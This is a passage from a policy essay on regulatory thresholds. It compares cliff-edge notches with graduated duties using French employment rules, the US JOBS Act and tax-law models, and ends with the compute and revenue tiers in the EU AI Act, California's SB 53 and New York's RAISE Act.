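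They estimate that the rules cost a firm as much as a one-time payment of about one year's average salary plus a 0.04% payroll tax. For a firm with 50 employees, the tax comes to 2% of one salary a year, or a fifth of a salary at a 10% discount rate. Crossing the threshold therefore costs about 1.2 salaries, and delaying these costs by five years would save nearly half a salary.

Delaying a duty has a further advantage when the cost of complying is one-off. An owner whose orders have just increased can't be sure the increase will last, and can't recover the money spent on complying if orders fall. In Gourio and Roys's model, firms whose fortunes vary more wait longer before they cross the threshold. A firm that could grow first and pay only if the growth lasted would have less reason to wait.

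The effect on the whole economy appears modest. Gourio and Roys calculate that abolishing the rules would raise output by 0.27% if the number of firms stayed the same, but by only 0.02% to 0.03%, net of the costs of starting firms, if that number could adjust.

### Two counts of the same firms

Much of the cluster of firms at 49 employees may come from how firms report their headcounts rather than how many people they employ. Most researchers who have studied it, including Gourio and Roys, used the headcounts that firms enter on their tax returns. In *Les entreprises sous-déclarent-elles leur effectif à 49 salariés pour contourner la loi*, Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022) recalculated the headcounts from payroll records, which list the employees for whom each firm pays social contributions, and found that the cluster disappeared.

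At most sizes, about half of firms report fewer employees than their payroll shows, but this share rises to about 70% at 50 employees. Leaving out exactly one employee becomes more common at a true size of 50, leaving out two becomes more common at 51, and so on, which honest mistakes would not produce.

A firm runs little risk by declaring a false headcount on its tax return, because the tax authority neither uses nor checks the figure. But the false figure can help the firm avoid its duties. The legal headcount is hard to work out, and the declared one is often the only public information about a firm's size, so a union looking for firms that should have a works council would probably rely on it. Askenazy and colleagues found that the share of firms with a works council the following year jumped from about 25% to 60% as the declared headcount passed 49, but hardly changed as the payroll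 headcount passed the same point.

The firms that under-reported also later grew about as fast as the others, so the cluster is poor evidence that the duties hold firms back. In the firm model, false reporting corresponds to a very low k, which means a small burden can produce a large spike. Gourio and Roys's estimates of lost output are therefore probably too high.

### Five years above the line

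France changed its employee thresholds with the PACTE law of May 2019. Since January 2020, most duties that depend on headcount have started at 11, 50 or 250 employees. Many of them now use the same measure, the social security headcount, which is the monthly average for the previous calendar year.

The law also introduced a multi-year test. A threshold counts once a firm has reached or exceeded it for five consecutive calendar years ("cinq années civiles consécutives", as quoted by the law firm Soulier Avocats). If the firm then spends one full calendar year below the threshold, its duties end and the count goes back to zero.

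The test applies to thresholds in other codes and laws only if they expressly refer to the social security headcount, according to a technical note by Ucanss (2019), the employers' federation for the French social security bodies. The duty to share profits with employees refers to it, but the works council remains under the Labour Code. In a written answer published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, the government said that a firm must widen its council's powers one year after it has had more than 50 employees for 12 consecutive months.

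As a result, a growing French company now takes on duties one by one. According to the accounting firm Baker Tilly (2022), a company that reaches 11 employees must immediately begin updating its workplace risk assessment every year, set up a works council after 12 consecutive months, and pay a higher training levy after five years.

While parliament was debating the law, a group of Socialist deputies objected to the restart in *Amendement no 702* (Potier, Battistel and colleagues, 2019). They argued that firms would plan over several years to avoid their duties, and that headcounts would cluster around the thresholds. They proposed a three-year test, and the same period for a firm to leave the regime after shrinking. The Assembly rejected the proposal. El Guerrab, Brial and Pancher made the same objection in *Amendement no 520* but never moved the amendment.

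The firm model supports them. In the yearly version, suppose a firm shrinks to just below the line every fifth year. Each dip saves it the next five years of duties, which at a discount rate of 10% are worth 3.79 times the yearly cost, or 30.3. A firm therefore gains from dipping if it would lose less than 30.3 by shrinking for a year, which is true of firms up to 7.8 units above the line. With a three-year test, firms up to 6.3 units above the line would gain. If the duties began at once, only firms up to 4 units above the line would avoid them.

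These figures overstate the danger, because few firms could dismiss several people for a year and then rehire them without heavy costs. But a firm with 50 or 51 employees could easily drop below the threshold by filling a vacancy late.

France's previous rule gave firms less reason to dip briefly below the threshold, because a dip did not erase the months they had already spent above it. Between 2001 and 2019, according to Askenazy and colleagues, a firm became subject to the duties once it had been above 50 employees for at least 12 months of the previous three years, and it then had a year to comply. Lawmakers could adopt a longer test without letting a short dip reset the count, for example by counting any five of the last seven years. A firm would then have to stay below the threshold for at least three years in every seven to avoid the duties.

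### What changed after 2020

The early evidence was encouraging. *Comité de suivi et d'évaluation de la loi PACTE Quatrième rapport* (2023), published by France Stratégie, the government's policy advisory body, compared the number of firms just below and just above the thresholds of 11, 20 and 50 employees. Between 2018 and 2022, the gaps narrowed or stayed the same, which the report described as consistent with a milder threshold effect.

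A later study from the same body, *Comment se comportent les entreprises à l'approche des seuils d'effectif* (Mikayelyan, Moura and Zbalah, 2025), drew more cautious conclusions. It compared tax and payroll records from before and after the reform. The 2018 tax records list 1,213 firms with 49 employees and 537 with 50. The table shows how many firms reported 50 or 51 employees for every 100 that reported 48 or 49.

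| Year | Firms at 50 or 51 per 100 firms at 48 or 49 |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 39 |
| 2017 | 38 |
| 2018 | 41 |
| 2019 | 45 |
| 2020 | 48 |
| 2021 | 50 |
| 2022 | 52 |

The improvement began before the five-year test took effect in 2020, so the test cannot explain all of it. Mikayelyan and colleagues suggest that the test may have made employers less worried about crossing the line and so more honest. They also note that since 2018 the agency that collects social contributions has told firms their official headcount each year, which may have led them to correct the figure on their tax returns.

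The payroll records, which are complete and officially checked, show no marked cluster of firms at 49 employees in either 2018 or 2022, but they do show a wider, lower bulge from 30 to 49. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the number of French firms falls in nearly a straight line as size increases, but the number with 30 to 49 employees is above that line. The excess averaged about 4,370 firms between 2015 and 2022. If all of them had passed 50 employees, France would have had 15% more firms above the threshold in 2018.

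The threshold may therefore discourage growth long before a firm gets close to it. An owner with 35 employees might decide not to expand if growth leads to a works council. But the estimate assumes that the line would have been straight without the threshold, and Mikayelyan and colleagues acknowledge that other economic or institutional causes could have bent it.

The reform did not reduce the bulge, which was an excess of 4,552 firms in 2019 and 4,792 in 2022. Firms of all sizes grew faster after 2020, probably because of the strong job market. Mikayelyan and colleagues did not find that firms near the line were splitting into subsidiaries, replacing workers with machines or using more trainees and apprentices, who do not count towards the threshold. They had no suitable data on subcontracting.

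These results come too early to settle the argument about the restart. A firm that first passed 50 employees in 2020 would not have faced the delayed duties until 2025, so data ending in 2022 can't show whether firms dip below 50 in their fifth year. The works council, one of the main duties at 50, never moved to the five-year test. The Sénat's *Proposition de loi tendant à relever de 50 à 100 salariés*, a bill in the upper house, would double the threshold and provide for an official evaluation of the new mechanism. Gourio and Roys's model suggests that a higher threshold would achieve little, since raising it to 75 would bring only about a fifth of the gain from abolishing the rules.

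### The American on-ramp

The United States lets newly listed companies delay some reporting and audit duties for five years or until they become too large, whichever comes first. The JOBS Act of 2012 calls them emerging growth companies, and lawyers call the lighter regime an on-ramp. A company qualifies if its yearly revenue is below a limit, originally $1 billion and now $1.235 billion according to Deloitte's *Emerging Growth Companies*. It can then publish fewer years of accounts, disclose less about executives' pay and omit an outside auditor's report on its financial controls.

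The five-year limit gives a company no reason to stay small, because staying small does not extend it, but the change can still be abrupt. The Securities Law Blog describes an executive of a biotechnology company that was about to lose the status asking for relief at a 2017 meeting of an official advisory committee. The main concern was the requirement for an auditor's report. Complying with it costs a company with a stock market value of $75 million to $250 million more than $250,000 a year on average.

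The size limit does give companies a reason to stay small, because a company loses its exemptions early if its *public float*, the market value of the shares held by outside investors, is $700 million or more on the last business day of its second financial quarter. Divakaruni and Jones (2021), in *Disclosure, Firm Growth, and the JOBS Act*, found a break in the distribution of floats at $700 million, with more companies just below it than chance would explain (p = 0.006). They found no such break among companies without the exemptions.

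Companies can lower their float by buying back shares. Divakaruni and Jones found that companies with floats near or above $700 million were more likely to do so in the six months before the test date, and much less likely in the six months after. Like the banks that cut their derivatives for 31 December, these companies seem to have managed their float for a single day's measurement. The size limit also makes the on-ramp much shorter than it looks, since the median company keeps its exemptions for only two years.

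Firms can save a lot of money by staying below a threshold. In *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2022) found that firms bunch below several public float thresholds in American securities law, and estimated that the rules together cost the median listed firm 4.1% of its market value.

But the delay may hurt investors. Divakaruni and Jones found that companies spent 19% less on buildings and equipment and 14% less on research when they lost their exemptions, yet their market value held up better relative to their assets. They conclude that fuller disclosure made managers invest more carefully.

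Hinshaw's *JOBS Act*, a law firm's guide, explains that a company that loses the status cannot get it back by shrinking. This removes the incentive, present under the French rules, to drop back below the threshold after crossing it. But it also makes the first crossing more consequential, because a company pushed over the threshold by a brief rise in its share price permanently loses its remaining years of the status.

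In May 2026, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, proposed to change both parts of the design. Under the proposal, *Enhancing the Public Company Reporting Framework* (2026), no company would face the full duties in its first 60 months of reporting, which the law firm Cleary calls a guaranteed five-year on-ramp. A young company would no longer need to hold down its float to keep its exemptions.

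After five years, the full duties would begin only if the company's float, measured at the average share price over ten trading days, had reached $2 billion two years running. The average makes a one-day dip in the price less useful for staying below the line. But the two-year test has the same weakness as the French one, since a company that fell below the line every other year would never face the full duties.

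Georgiev (2026), a law professor at the University of Miami, objected in a letter to the SEC that the proposal would turn a temporary on-ramp into a permanent default. About 81% of public companies would have the lighter duties, and those that stayed below $2 billion would keep them permanently. Most of the change therefore comes from the higher threshold and wider exemptions, and only a small part from phasing duties in over time.

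## When a single simple line is better

Slopes, tiers and delays all make a rule longer. A slope needs a formula, tiers need extra thresholds, and the French five-year test needs five years of headcounts. A long enough slope removes most of the loss that a cliff causes, but officials and firms have to apply the longer rule. Defenders of a single line usually say it is cheaper to check, leads to fewer disputes and is easier to understand.

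### A yes or no for each firm

An official applying a single line only has to know which side of it a firm is on. Suppose a set of duties begins at sales of £10 million, and the official can estimate any firm's sales to within 10%. That is accurate enough for every firm except those estimated at between about £9 million and £11 million. If the duties rose with sales, the official would need an accurate sales figure for every firm in the range where they rise.

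Some American laws lengthen the sentence for selling drugs within 1,000 feet of a school. As Kolber (2016) notes in *The Bumpiness of Criminal Law*, it is easier to establish that a sale took place inside the zone than to measure how far it was from the edge.

However, a figure used on a slope needn't be very accurate. Suppose the duties cost £80,000, and an official overestimates a firm's sales by £100,000. With a cliff at £10 million, a firm with actual sales of £9.95 million would wrongly bear the full £80,000. If the £80,000 built up over £16 million of sales, the same error would change a firm's bill by at most £500. Officials also don't need a precise figure for firms beyond the end of the slope, because those firms bear the full burden.

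A graduated duty needs a figure to scale with, and often one already exists, such as a house's price or a car's fuel economy. The case for a yes-or-no test is much stronger where there is no agreed scale, as with the capability of AI models.

### Many small disputes or a few large ones

Slemrod compares the two designs to ways of grading students. If a university gives number grades from 0 to 100, every student has a small reason to ask for one more point. With letter grades, only students near a boundary have a reason to complain, but they complain more vigorously.

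Suppose the firm model has one firm at each unit of size, and any firm that appeals can get its measured size reduced by 2 units. If the full duty of 8 applies at a single line, the two firms just above it can each save 8 by appealing, and no other firm can save anything. If the duty builds up to 8 over 16 units instead, fifteen firms can save 1 each and two can save 0.5 each, so the total possible saving is 16 in both cases.

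If an appeal costs 3, both firms at the cliff appeal and no firm on the slope does. If it costs 0.75, there are still two appeals at the cliff but fifteen on the slope. A slope therefore leads to fewer disputes when appeals are expensive, and a cliff leads to fewer when they are cheap, such as when a firm can object by letter.

When a threshold sharply raises the penalty, a small distinction can be worth taking to the highest court. In *Smith v. United States* (1993), a man had offered to trade a machine gun with a silencer for two ounces of cocaine. "Using" such a gun in a drug crime carried a minimum sentence of thirty years. Lower courts had disagreed about whether trading a gun counted as using it, and the Supreme Court decided that it did.

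Kolber argues that prosecutors and defendants settle borderline cases somewhere in the middle only when the facts are uncertain, so plea bargaining does not remove the cliff. A defendant with a 50% chance of a thirty-year sentence may accept fifteen years. But a drug seller who can prove that the sale took place 1,005 feet from a school has no reason to accept any extra punishment, and a prosecutor who can prove that it took place 995 feet away has no reason to offer a reduction.

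### Lines that people notice

Slemrod suggests that lawmakers may choose notches because they stand out and are easier to understand than a changing rate, but says there is little evidence about this. Charities and employers do use notches on purpose. Some charities publish donors' names under titles such as "founder", according to how much each person gave, and donations cluster at the minimum for each title. Employers pay bonuses to salespeople who reach a target. In both cases the reward lies above the line, so people have a reason to reach it. That incentive ends once they do, and a salesperson who has already met this year's target may hold back further sales for next year.

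When crossing a line brings a burden, the same attention leads people to avoid crossing it. Even when lawmakers want people to respond to a line, a strong response can be wasteful. Sallee and Slemrod calculated that notched fuel-economy schemes gave carmakers an average incentive of $4,720 for each extra mile per gallon, when $800 would have matched the benefit to society. The resulting improvements cost more than they were worth.

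Germany has taxed some incomes at a continuously rising marginal rate since 2004, so a large population can evidently live with a smooth schedule. Many Germans file electronically using government software, which may be why the formula causes little trouble. Software can calculate the tax, but people still have to understand the schedule when deciding whether to take on more work. People misread both cliff-edge and graduated schedules, as some Pakistani taxpayers did with notches and small South African companies did with a kink.

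### An income tax with no running costs

In 1971, the economist James Mirrlees worked out what the best income tax would look like if a government could choose any schedule and running it cost nothing. Slemrod explains that the marginal rate in such a tax is always between 0% and 100%. This rules out notches, where earning one more dollar adds more than a dollar to the tax bill.

The intuition is that a government can get the same result without a notch. In the earlier example, everyone pays a 20% tax, and anyone who earns more than 100 pays a further charge of 2. If the government replaces this notch with a marginal rate of 100% on earnings between 100 and 102.5, tax rises from 20 to 22.5 over that range while take-home pay stays at 80, and everyone who earns more than 102.5 pays the same tax as before.

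Under either schedule, nobody who could choose their earnings freely would choose an amount inside the range, so people's choices and tax bills would not change. The schedules differ only for people who end up there by mistake. Someone who earns 101, for example, keeps 80 instead of 78.80.

A notch can still be useful when the government is limited to very simple schedules. Slemrod cites an argument by Blinder and Rosen (1985) about subsidies for activities such as charitable giving. Suppose someone would give $900 without a subsidy. A subsidy of 10% on all gifts costs the government at least $90, even if they give nothing extra. A single payment of $50 to anyone who gives $1,000 costs nothing unless this donor reaches the line, though the government also has to pay it to people who would have given $1,000 anyway.

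### Firms that cost more to tax than they pay

Mirrlees's result leaves out the cost of collecting the tax. Dharmapala, Slemrod and Wilson (2011), in *Tax policy and the missing middle*, built a model in which the government spends a fixed sum on each firm it taxes, whatever the firm's size. They found that it can be best to exempt small firms completely, even though some larger firms then shrink to qualify. This leaves a "missing middle", a range of sizes with no firms.

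Suppose a government taxes sales at 10% and spends 5 collecting the tax from each firm. A firm with sales of 20 pays only 2, so taxing it wastes money, and the government exempts firms with sales of up to 50. A firm with sales of 55, which would have paid 5.5, may now shrink to 50.

The damage from this is small. The firm would give up at most 5.5 in profit to avoid a tax of 5.5, and the government saves 5 in collection costs. The tax only moves money from the firm to the state, so society loses at most 0.5. Firms that shrink further can cause a larger loss. A firm that would have sold 70 might give up up to 7 in profit, which would leave society 2 worse off.

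If a slope replaced the cliff, so that the 10% tax applied only to sales above 50, the government would lose money on every taxed firm with sales below 100. A firm with sales of 55, for example, would pay 0.5 but still cost 5 to tax. Dharmapala and colleagues raise this objection to a smooth schedule, and in their model even the best flexible schedule starts with a jump that covers the cost of collection. The tax is relatively low for firms just above the exemption, which discourages them from shrinking, and then rises steeply. The result is a small notch followed by a slope, as when lawmakers could phase in only part of a burden.

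Exempting small firms may sacrifice little revenue. Dharmapala and colleagues cite figures for Kenya, where 0.4% of business taxpayers paid over 61% of revenue. But if the exemption is so low that only a few firms use it, those firms give up about as much profit as they save in tax, so the government loses revenue with almost no benefit to them. The model assumes that officials can observe every firm's output at no cost and that firms cannot split up, and both assumptions favour the exemption.

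### Exempting firms that do harm

For a safety or pollution rule, the harm that exempt firms do matters as well as the cost of regulating them. In *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions*, Kaplow (2017) shows that the incentive to shrink to escape such a rule can be too strong or too weak, so a firm that shrinks does not always make society worse off. An exempt firm does more harm per unit, but it produces fewer units, and regulated firms usually do some harm too.

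Suppose a rule exempts firms that produce up to 40 units. One firm would make the same profit by producing 100 units under the rule as by producing 40 units exempt from it, so how shrinking affects society depends only on the harm the firm does to others. Under the rule, that harm is 1 per unit.

| Harm per unit if exempt | Harm from 100 regulated units | Harm from 40 exempt units | Effect of shrinking |
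|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 80 | Harm falls by 20 |
| 2.5 | 100 | 100 | No change |
| 4 | 100 | 160 | Harm rises by 60 |

If harm per exempt unit is 2, the incentive to shrink is too weak, because society would gain if more firms shrank. If the harm is 4, the incentive is too strong.

The incentive is more likely to be too strong when firms shrink only a little. If this firm had to reduce output only from 52 units to 49, shrinking would increase total harm whenever the rule cuts harm per unit by more than about 6%, as any worthwhile rule should. The argument that shrinking can be good for society therefore applies mainly to firms that give up a lot of output.

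Kaplow also found that a more expensive rule does not necessarily justify a higher exemption. If lawmakers raise the line, a firm that was undecided between complying and staying below the old one avoids compliance costs but gives up an equal amount of profit. Firms that were already holding their output at the line produce more without being regulated, and so do more harm. If that harm is great enough, it is best to have no exemption, however much the rule costs. Kaplow cites evidence from the United States that production moved to small plants, which officials rarely inspected, and that this contributed to worse air quality.

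If the government could charge every firm for the harm it still does, at one rate for regulated output and another for exempt output, firms could correctly decide for themselves whether to come under the rule. Even then, no firm would choose a size within a certain range, because a firm that accepts the fixed cost of compliance needs enough output to make it worthwhile. A gap in firm sizes above a threshold therefore doesn't prove that the threshold is badly designed.

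### Precise slopes and vague lines

Lawyers have long debated whether the law should use rules, such as a ban on driving above 60 miles per hour, or standards, such as a ban on driving at an unsafe speed. The rule is easier to apply, but it punishes someone who drives at 65 on an empty road and permits 59 on a crowded, icy one. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), Kaplow argued that rules take lawmakers more work to write, while standards leave drivers and courts to work out what the law means in each case. Rules therefore tend to suit common situations, and standards rare ones.

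Kolber points out that choosing between a rule and a standard is separate from choosing between a cliff and a slope. The first choice determines how the law defines a line and the second determines what happens to people who cross it, so either a rule or a standard can be combined with either a cliff or a slope.

| | Flat penalty | Graduated penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | $100 for driving above 60 mph | $10 for each mph above 60 |
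| Standard | $100 for driving at an unsafe speed | A fine that rises with the danger |

A graduated rule can be as precise as a single threshold. An officer who has measured a speed of 72 can calculate a $120 fine without more evidence. Grading makes a law harder to apply only when it requires a measurement that nobody would otherwise take.

Kolber argues that criminal law has too many cliffs. Most theories of punishment treat blame and danger as matters of degree, but the law often makes punishment jump at a threshold when it could increase gradually. In Arkansas, selling drugs within 1,000 feet of a school can add ten years to a sentence, while a sale one foot further away adds nothing. The common reply that the law has to draw a line somewhere doesn't explain why so much should depend on it. Kolber suggests adding one day for each foot inside the zone, which would mean almost three extra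 years right next to the school and one extra day near the edge. Fox and Goldin (2020) similarly conclude in *Sharp Lines and Sliding Scales in Tax Law* that sliding scales are often practical in tax law and can serve its aims better.

A slope also makes a misplaced line less serious. Kolber (2021) argues in *Line Drawing in the Dark* that lawmakers and juries often have little information about where a line should go. With a cliff, a small mistake can change someone's sentence by years.

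Suppose a zone that ends at 1,000 feet should have ended at 900, and there is one offender at each foot. If every sale inside the zone adds 1,000 days, 100 people each serve 1,000 days too many, or 100,000 days in all. If the penalty instead grows by a day for each foot inside the line, about 1,000 people each serve up to 100 days too many, or about 95,000 days in all. The gradual penalty hardly reduces the total error, but it prevents very large errors for individuals. This is a strong argument for it if an error ten times as large is more than ten times as bad, which is probably true of time in prison, but the argument is weaker for small sums of money.

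### Objections to grading by degree

Kolber acknowledges several disadvantages of slopes besides the cost of finding facts. A perfectly smooth scale is sometimes impossible. The first night in prison is much worse than the thousandth, partly because any prison sentence makes it harder to find work, so even a very short sentence is a large jump from no prison at all. Fixed penalties may also give people clearer warning of what they face and may limit racial and other biases by leaving judges less discretion. These last two concerns apply to slopes that depend on a judge's assessment, but much less to a formula such as one day per foot.

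*Disorder and Discontinuity in Law and Morality* (2021) argues that courts make either-or decisions because it is generally impossible to rank cases by how far they belong in a category, for reasons familiar from voting theory. Without such a ranking, a court cannot give someone 60% of a treatment for being 60% of the way to belonging in the category.

The difficulty is clearest when a category depends on several factors. American tax law uses twenty to decide whether a worker is an employee or an independent contractor. A simple example would use three of these factors and rank three workers by how much each resembles an employee.

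| Factor | Most like an employee | Middle | Least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the hours | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
| Who owns the tools | Ben | Cleo | Ana |
| Who bears the losses | Cleo | Ana | Ben |

Ana is more like an employee than Ben on two of the three factors, Ben is more like one than Cleo on two, and Cleo is more like one than Ana on two. A court that compared them this way could not rank them, let alone say that one of them was 60% of an employee.

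This objection doesn't apply to a measure that is already a single number, such as a house price. Lawmakers can also avoid it by giving each factor a fixed weight, as the Federal Reserve does when it scores large banks. But people can then dispute the weights, and firms have a reason to lobby over them. *Discontinuities in Criminal Law* (2021) accepts that smoother law is desirable but finds that a similar problem limits it in practice, because people can reasonably disagree about which facts the law should measure and how to classify them.

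### Making a simple line harder to avoid

Lawmakers can also keep a cliff and make it harder to get around. An *aggregation rule* adds together things that people might otherwise divide, as stamp duty law does with linked purchases. Without one, a firm may be able to split in name only. Dharmapala and colleagues cite a report of Indian factories that put different names on their office doors so that each "firm" stayed below a limit of ten workers. A *look-back rule* measures a firm over several years. According to Slemrod's 2013 account, American corporations could use a simpler accounting method if their receipts over the previous three years averaged less than $5 million. Delaying $300,000 of receipts from December to January would lower one three-year average by only $100,000 and raise a later one by the same amount. Under either rule, the final test is still a yes or no. Both rules can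 also support a graduated duty, since a firm could otherwise split itself or shift its sales to reduce its obligations. However, officials have to find out which firms have the same owner and keep several years of records. Neither rule affects a firm that really stays small, so they can replace grading only where most avoidance happens on paper.

Another approach is to attach a benefit to the same line as the burden. Fennell (2020), in *Sizing Up Categories*, argues that people have less reason to manipulate a category when belonging to it has consequences that offset each other. Suppose firms above the line in the firm model must pay for audits but can also bid for certain public contracts. If crossing the line costs 8 and access to the contracts is worth 5, the remaining notch is 3, and the loss from firms that shrink to stay below it falls to 23% of what it was. This works only if most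 firms near the line value the benefit, because a firm that doesn't want public contracts still faces the full cliff.

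## How current AI rules divide developers into tiers

The main laws on advanced AI models sort developers into tiers by training compute, company revenue or both. The EU's AI Act sets compute thresholds at 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set thresholds at 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. Each threshold is a notch, a point where obligations jump, but some jumps are much larger than others.

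### The EU's two compute lines

The AI Act regulates *general-purpose AI models*, which can do a wide range of tasks and which other companies can build into their products. The Act doesn't set a training-compute threshold for these models, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) suggest one. A model normally qualifies if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video.

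The Act presumes that a model above 10^25 FLOP is as capable as the most advanced models and therefore poses *systemic risk*, meaning that it could do serious harm across the EU. The table gives the duties at each threshold, as listed in the guidelines and the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

| Training compute | Duties that begin |
|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | Keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training data, appoint an EU representative if based elsewhere |
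| 10^25 FLOP | Notify the Commission, test the model (including with simulated attacks), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model against theft |

The lower line, 10^23 FLOP, is only a guide. A model that took 10^24 FLOP to train but can only transcribe speech is exempt, and an unusually versatile model below the line can be covered. The Commission chose 10^23 because it is typical of the compute used to train models with about a billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers). But among its own examples, one model with 3.8 billion parameters took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, below the line, and one with 600 million took 1.3 × 10^23, above it.

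Training another of the example models took 370,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips and used 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Assuming $2 per chip-hour, 10^23 FLOP costs about $114,000, 10^25 about $11 million, and 10^26 about $114 million. If the duties for systemic risk cost $2 million per model, they would add about 18% to the cost of training a model at the EU's upper threshold (10^25 FLOP), but less than 2% at the American threshold (10^26 FLOP).

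The upper line is therefore a cliff for a developer with a modest budget, and it is steeper for developers who release their models under a free and open-source licence. These open-source developers need only a copyright policy and a summary of the training data until a model passes 10^25 FLOP, when they lose their exemptions and take on the other lower-tier duties along with the new ones.

The maximum fine does not jump at either line. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine any provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is therefore €15 million up to a turnover of €500 million, and then rises in proportion to turnover.

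### A presumption that developers can dispute

A developer must estimate its total compute before it starts the main training run. If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, the developer has two weeks to notify the Commission. In the notification, it can use test results or forecasts to argue that the model will not match the most advanced ones. It cannot rely on the safeguards it plans to add, because the Commission treats those as a way of managing the risk rather than as proof that there is none. The duties apply while the Commission considers the argument, and end only if the Commission accepts it.

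This argument becomes easier to make for a model of a given size as the best models improve. The European Commission will also consider how far a model is above the threshold, so a model at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP should have a better chance of exemption than one at 10^26. The burden a developer can expect therefore rises partly gradually above the threshold, even though the law imposes its duties all at once.

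Staying below the line is not completely safe either, because the Commission can designate a smaller model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent. Suppose a developer just above the line has a 30% chance of winning its argument, and one just below has a 20% chance of designation. The chance of bearing the duties then rises from 20% to 70% at the line, so crossing it adds an expected cost equal to half the full cost of the duties. In the firm model, halving a notch removes about 65% of the loss from firms that shrink. The real saving would be smaller, since preparing the argument costs money and the duties apply in the meantime.

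The measurement is also imprecise. The Commission requires developers to document their assumptions but accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30%, so a developer that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith may have used up to 1.17 × 10^25.

The 10^25 threshold dates from 2023, and many more models now reach it. France and Germany wanted to raise it to reduce the burden on local firms, according to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025). LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note that listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. In April, however, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months and that the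 Commission had not committed to changing it.

The Commission can move the line without a new law, and the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments to the AI Act, left that power in place. If the Commission raised the line to 10^26, training a model at the line would cost ten times as much, so the same duties would matter less to developers near it. But models between the old and new lines would no longer need a risk assessment unless the Commission designated them. A developer just above the present line might also postpone a release if it expected the line to rise soon, as some Scottish home buyers postponed purchases before their tax fell.

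### When another company modifies a model

When a developer continues to train its own model, the Commission adds the extra compute to the model's total. Another company that modifies the model becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original.

For an original model trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, this line is 2 × 10^25 FLOP. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the line is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other model. In this example, a company without the figure would face a line of about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a sixth of the line it would face with the figure.

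How sharply a company's duties increase at the line depends on the original model. A company that crosses the line only has to document its changes and the new training data, so this duty grows with the amount of work it did. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too, and the company has to assess and reduce that model's risks. The Commission believes few modifications are currently large enough to cross the line.

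### Relief for growing European firms

The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and these rules depend on what the system does. Small and medium-sized firms, which have fewer than 250 employees, have lighter paperwork. A firm that outgrew this category used to face the same rules as a large company.

The European Parliament and Council extended several of the reliefs to *small mid-caps*, partly to smooth this transition. ACT's *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026), a technology trade association's guide, puts the limits for these firms at 750 employees and €150 million in turnover. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a Spanish law firm's note, dates the law's publication to 24 July 2026, three days before it took effect.

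Small mid-caps can now submit a simplified form of the technical documentation, and the bodies that certify products must accept it. Under the law, a quality management system should also be proportionate to the provider's size, though the law gives no formula for scaling it.

The change moves a notch from 250 employees to 750, where it probably matters much less. In its 2021 proposal for the AI Act, the Commission estimated that meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. In a study for the Commission the same year, Renda and colleagues put the cost of a new quality management system at €193,000 to €330,000. For a company with a turnover of €150 million, €330,000 is about 0.2% of turnover, compared with about 17% for a company with €2 million. These estimates do not cover the duties for general-purpose models,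 which lawmakers added later.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both aim to prevent *catastrophic risk*, which they define as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that New York amended its law in March to resemble California's.

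The table compares the two laws. The California text comes from *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws. The New York text comes from the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

| Line | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Over 10^26 operations | Publish basic facts about each new model, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk, protect whistleblowers | Publish the same basic facts, report incidents within 72 hours, make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk |
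| Over 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework, summarise risk assessments for each new model, report every three months on risks from internal use, give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns | The same framework, summaries and reports, plus a disclosure statement every two years and a share of the regulator's costs |
| Maximum civil penalty for companies over both lines | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

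For a company with less than $500 million in revenue, crossing 10^26 operations adds little to its obligations. The basic facts it must publish are things like the model's release date, languages and intended uses, which most developers would publish anyway. The civil penalties in the table apply only to companies above both thresholds, although an employee in California can sue a smaller developer that punishes whistleblowing. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* also notes that most of SB 53's duties fall only on the larger developers.

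Crossing the revenue line brings a bigger increase in duties, but few companies would find it worth avoiding. Suppose the extra duties cost $2 million a year and a company keeps 20 cents of each additional dollar of revenue as profit. The dominated range is then $10 million wide ($2 million ÷ 0.2), so the company would be better off with revenue of $500 million than with revenue between $500 million and $510 million. A company whose revenue doubles every year would pass through that range in about ten days.

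Both laws use revenue from the previous calendar year and count the revenue of affiliates, meaning companies under common ownership or control. A group therefore can't get below the line by putting its AI work in a small subsidiary. Using the previous year's revenue also gives a growing company some time to prepare.

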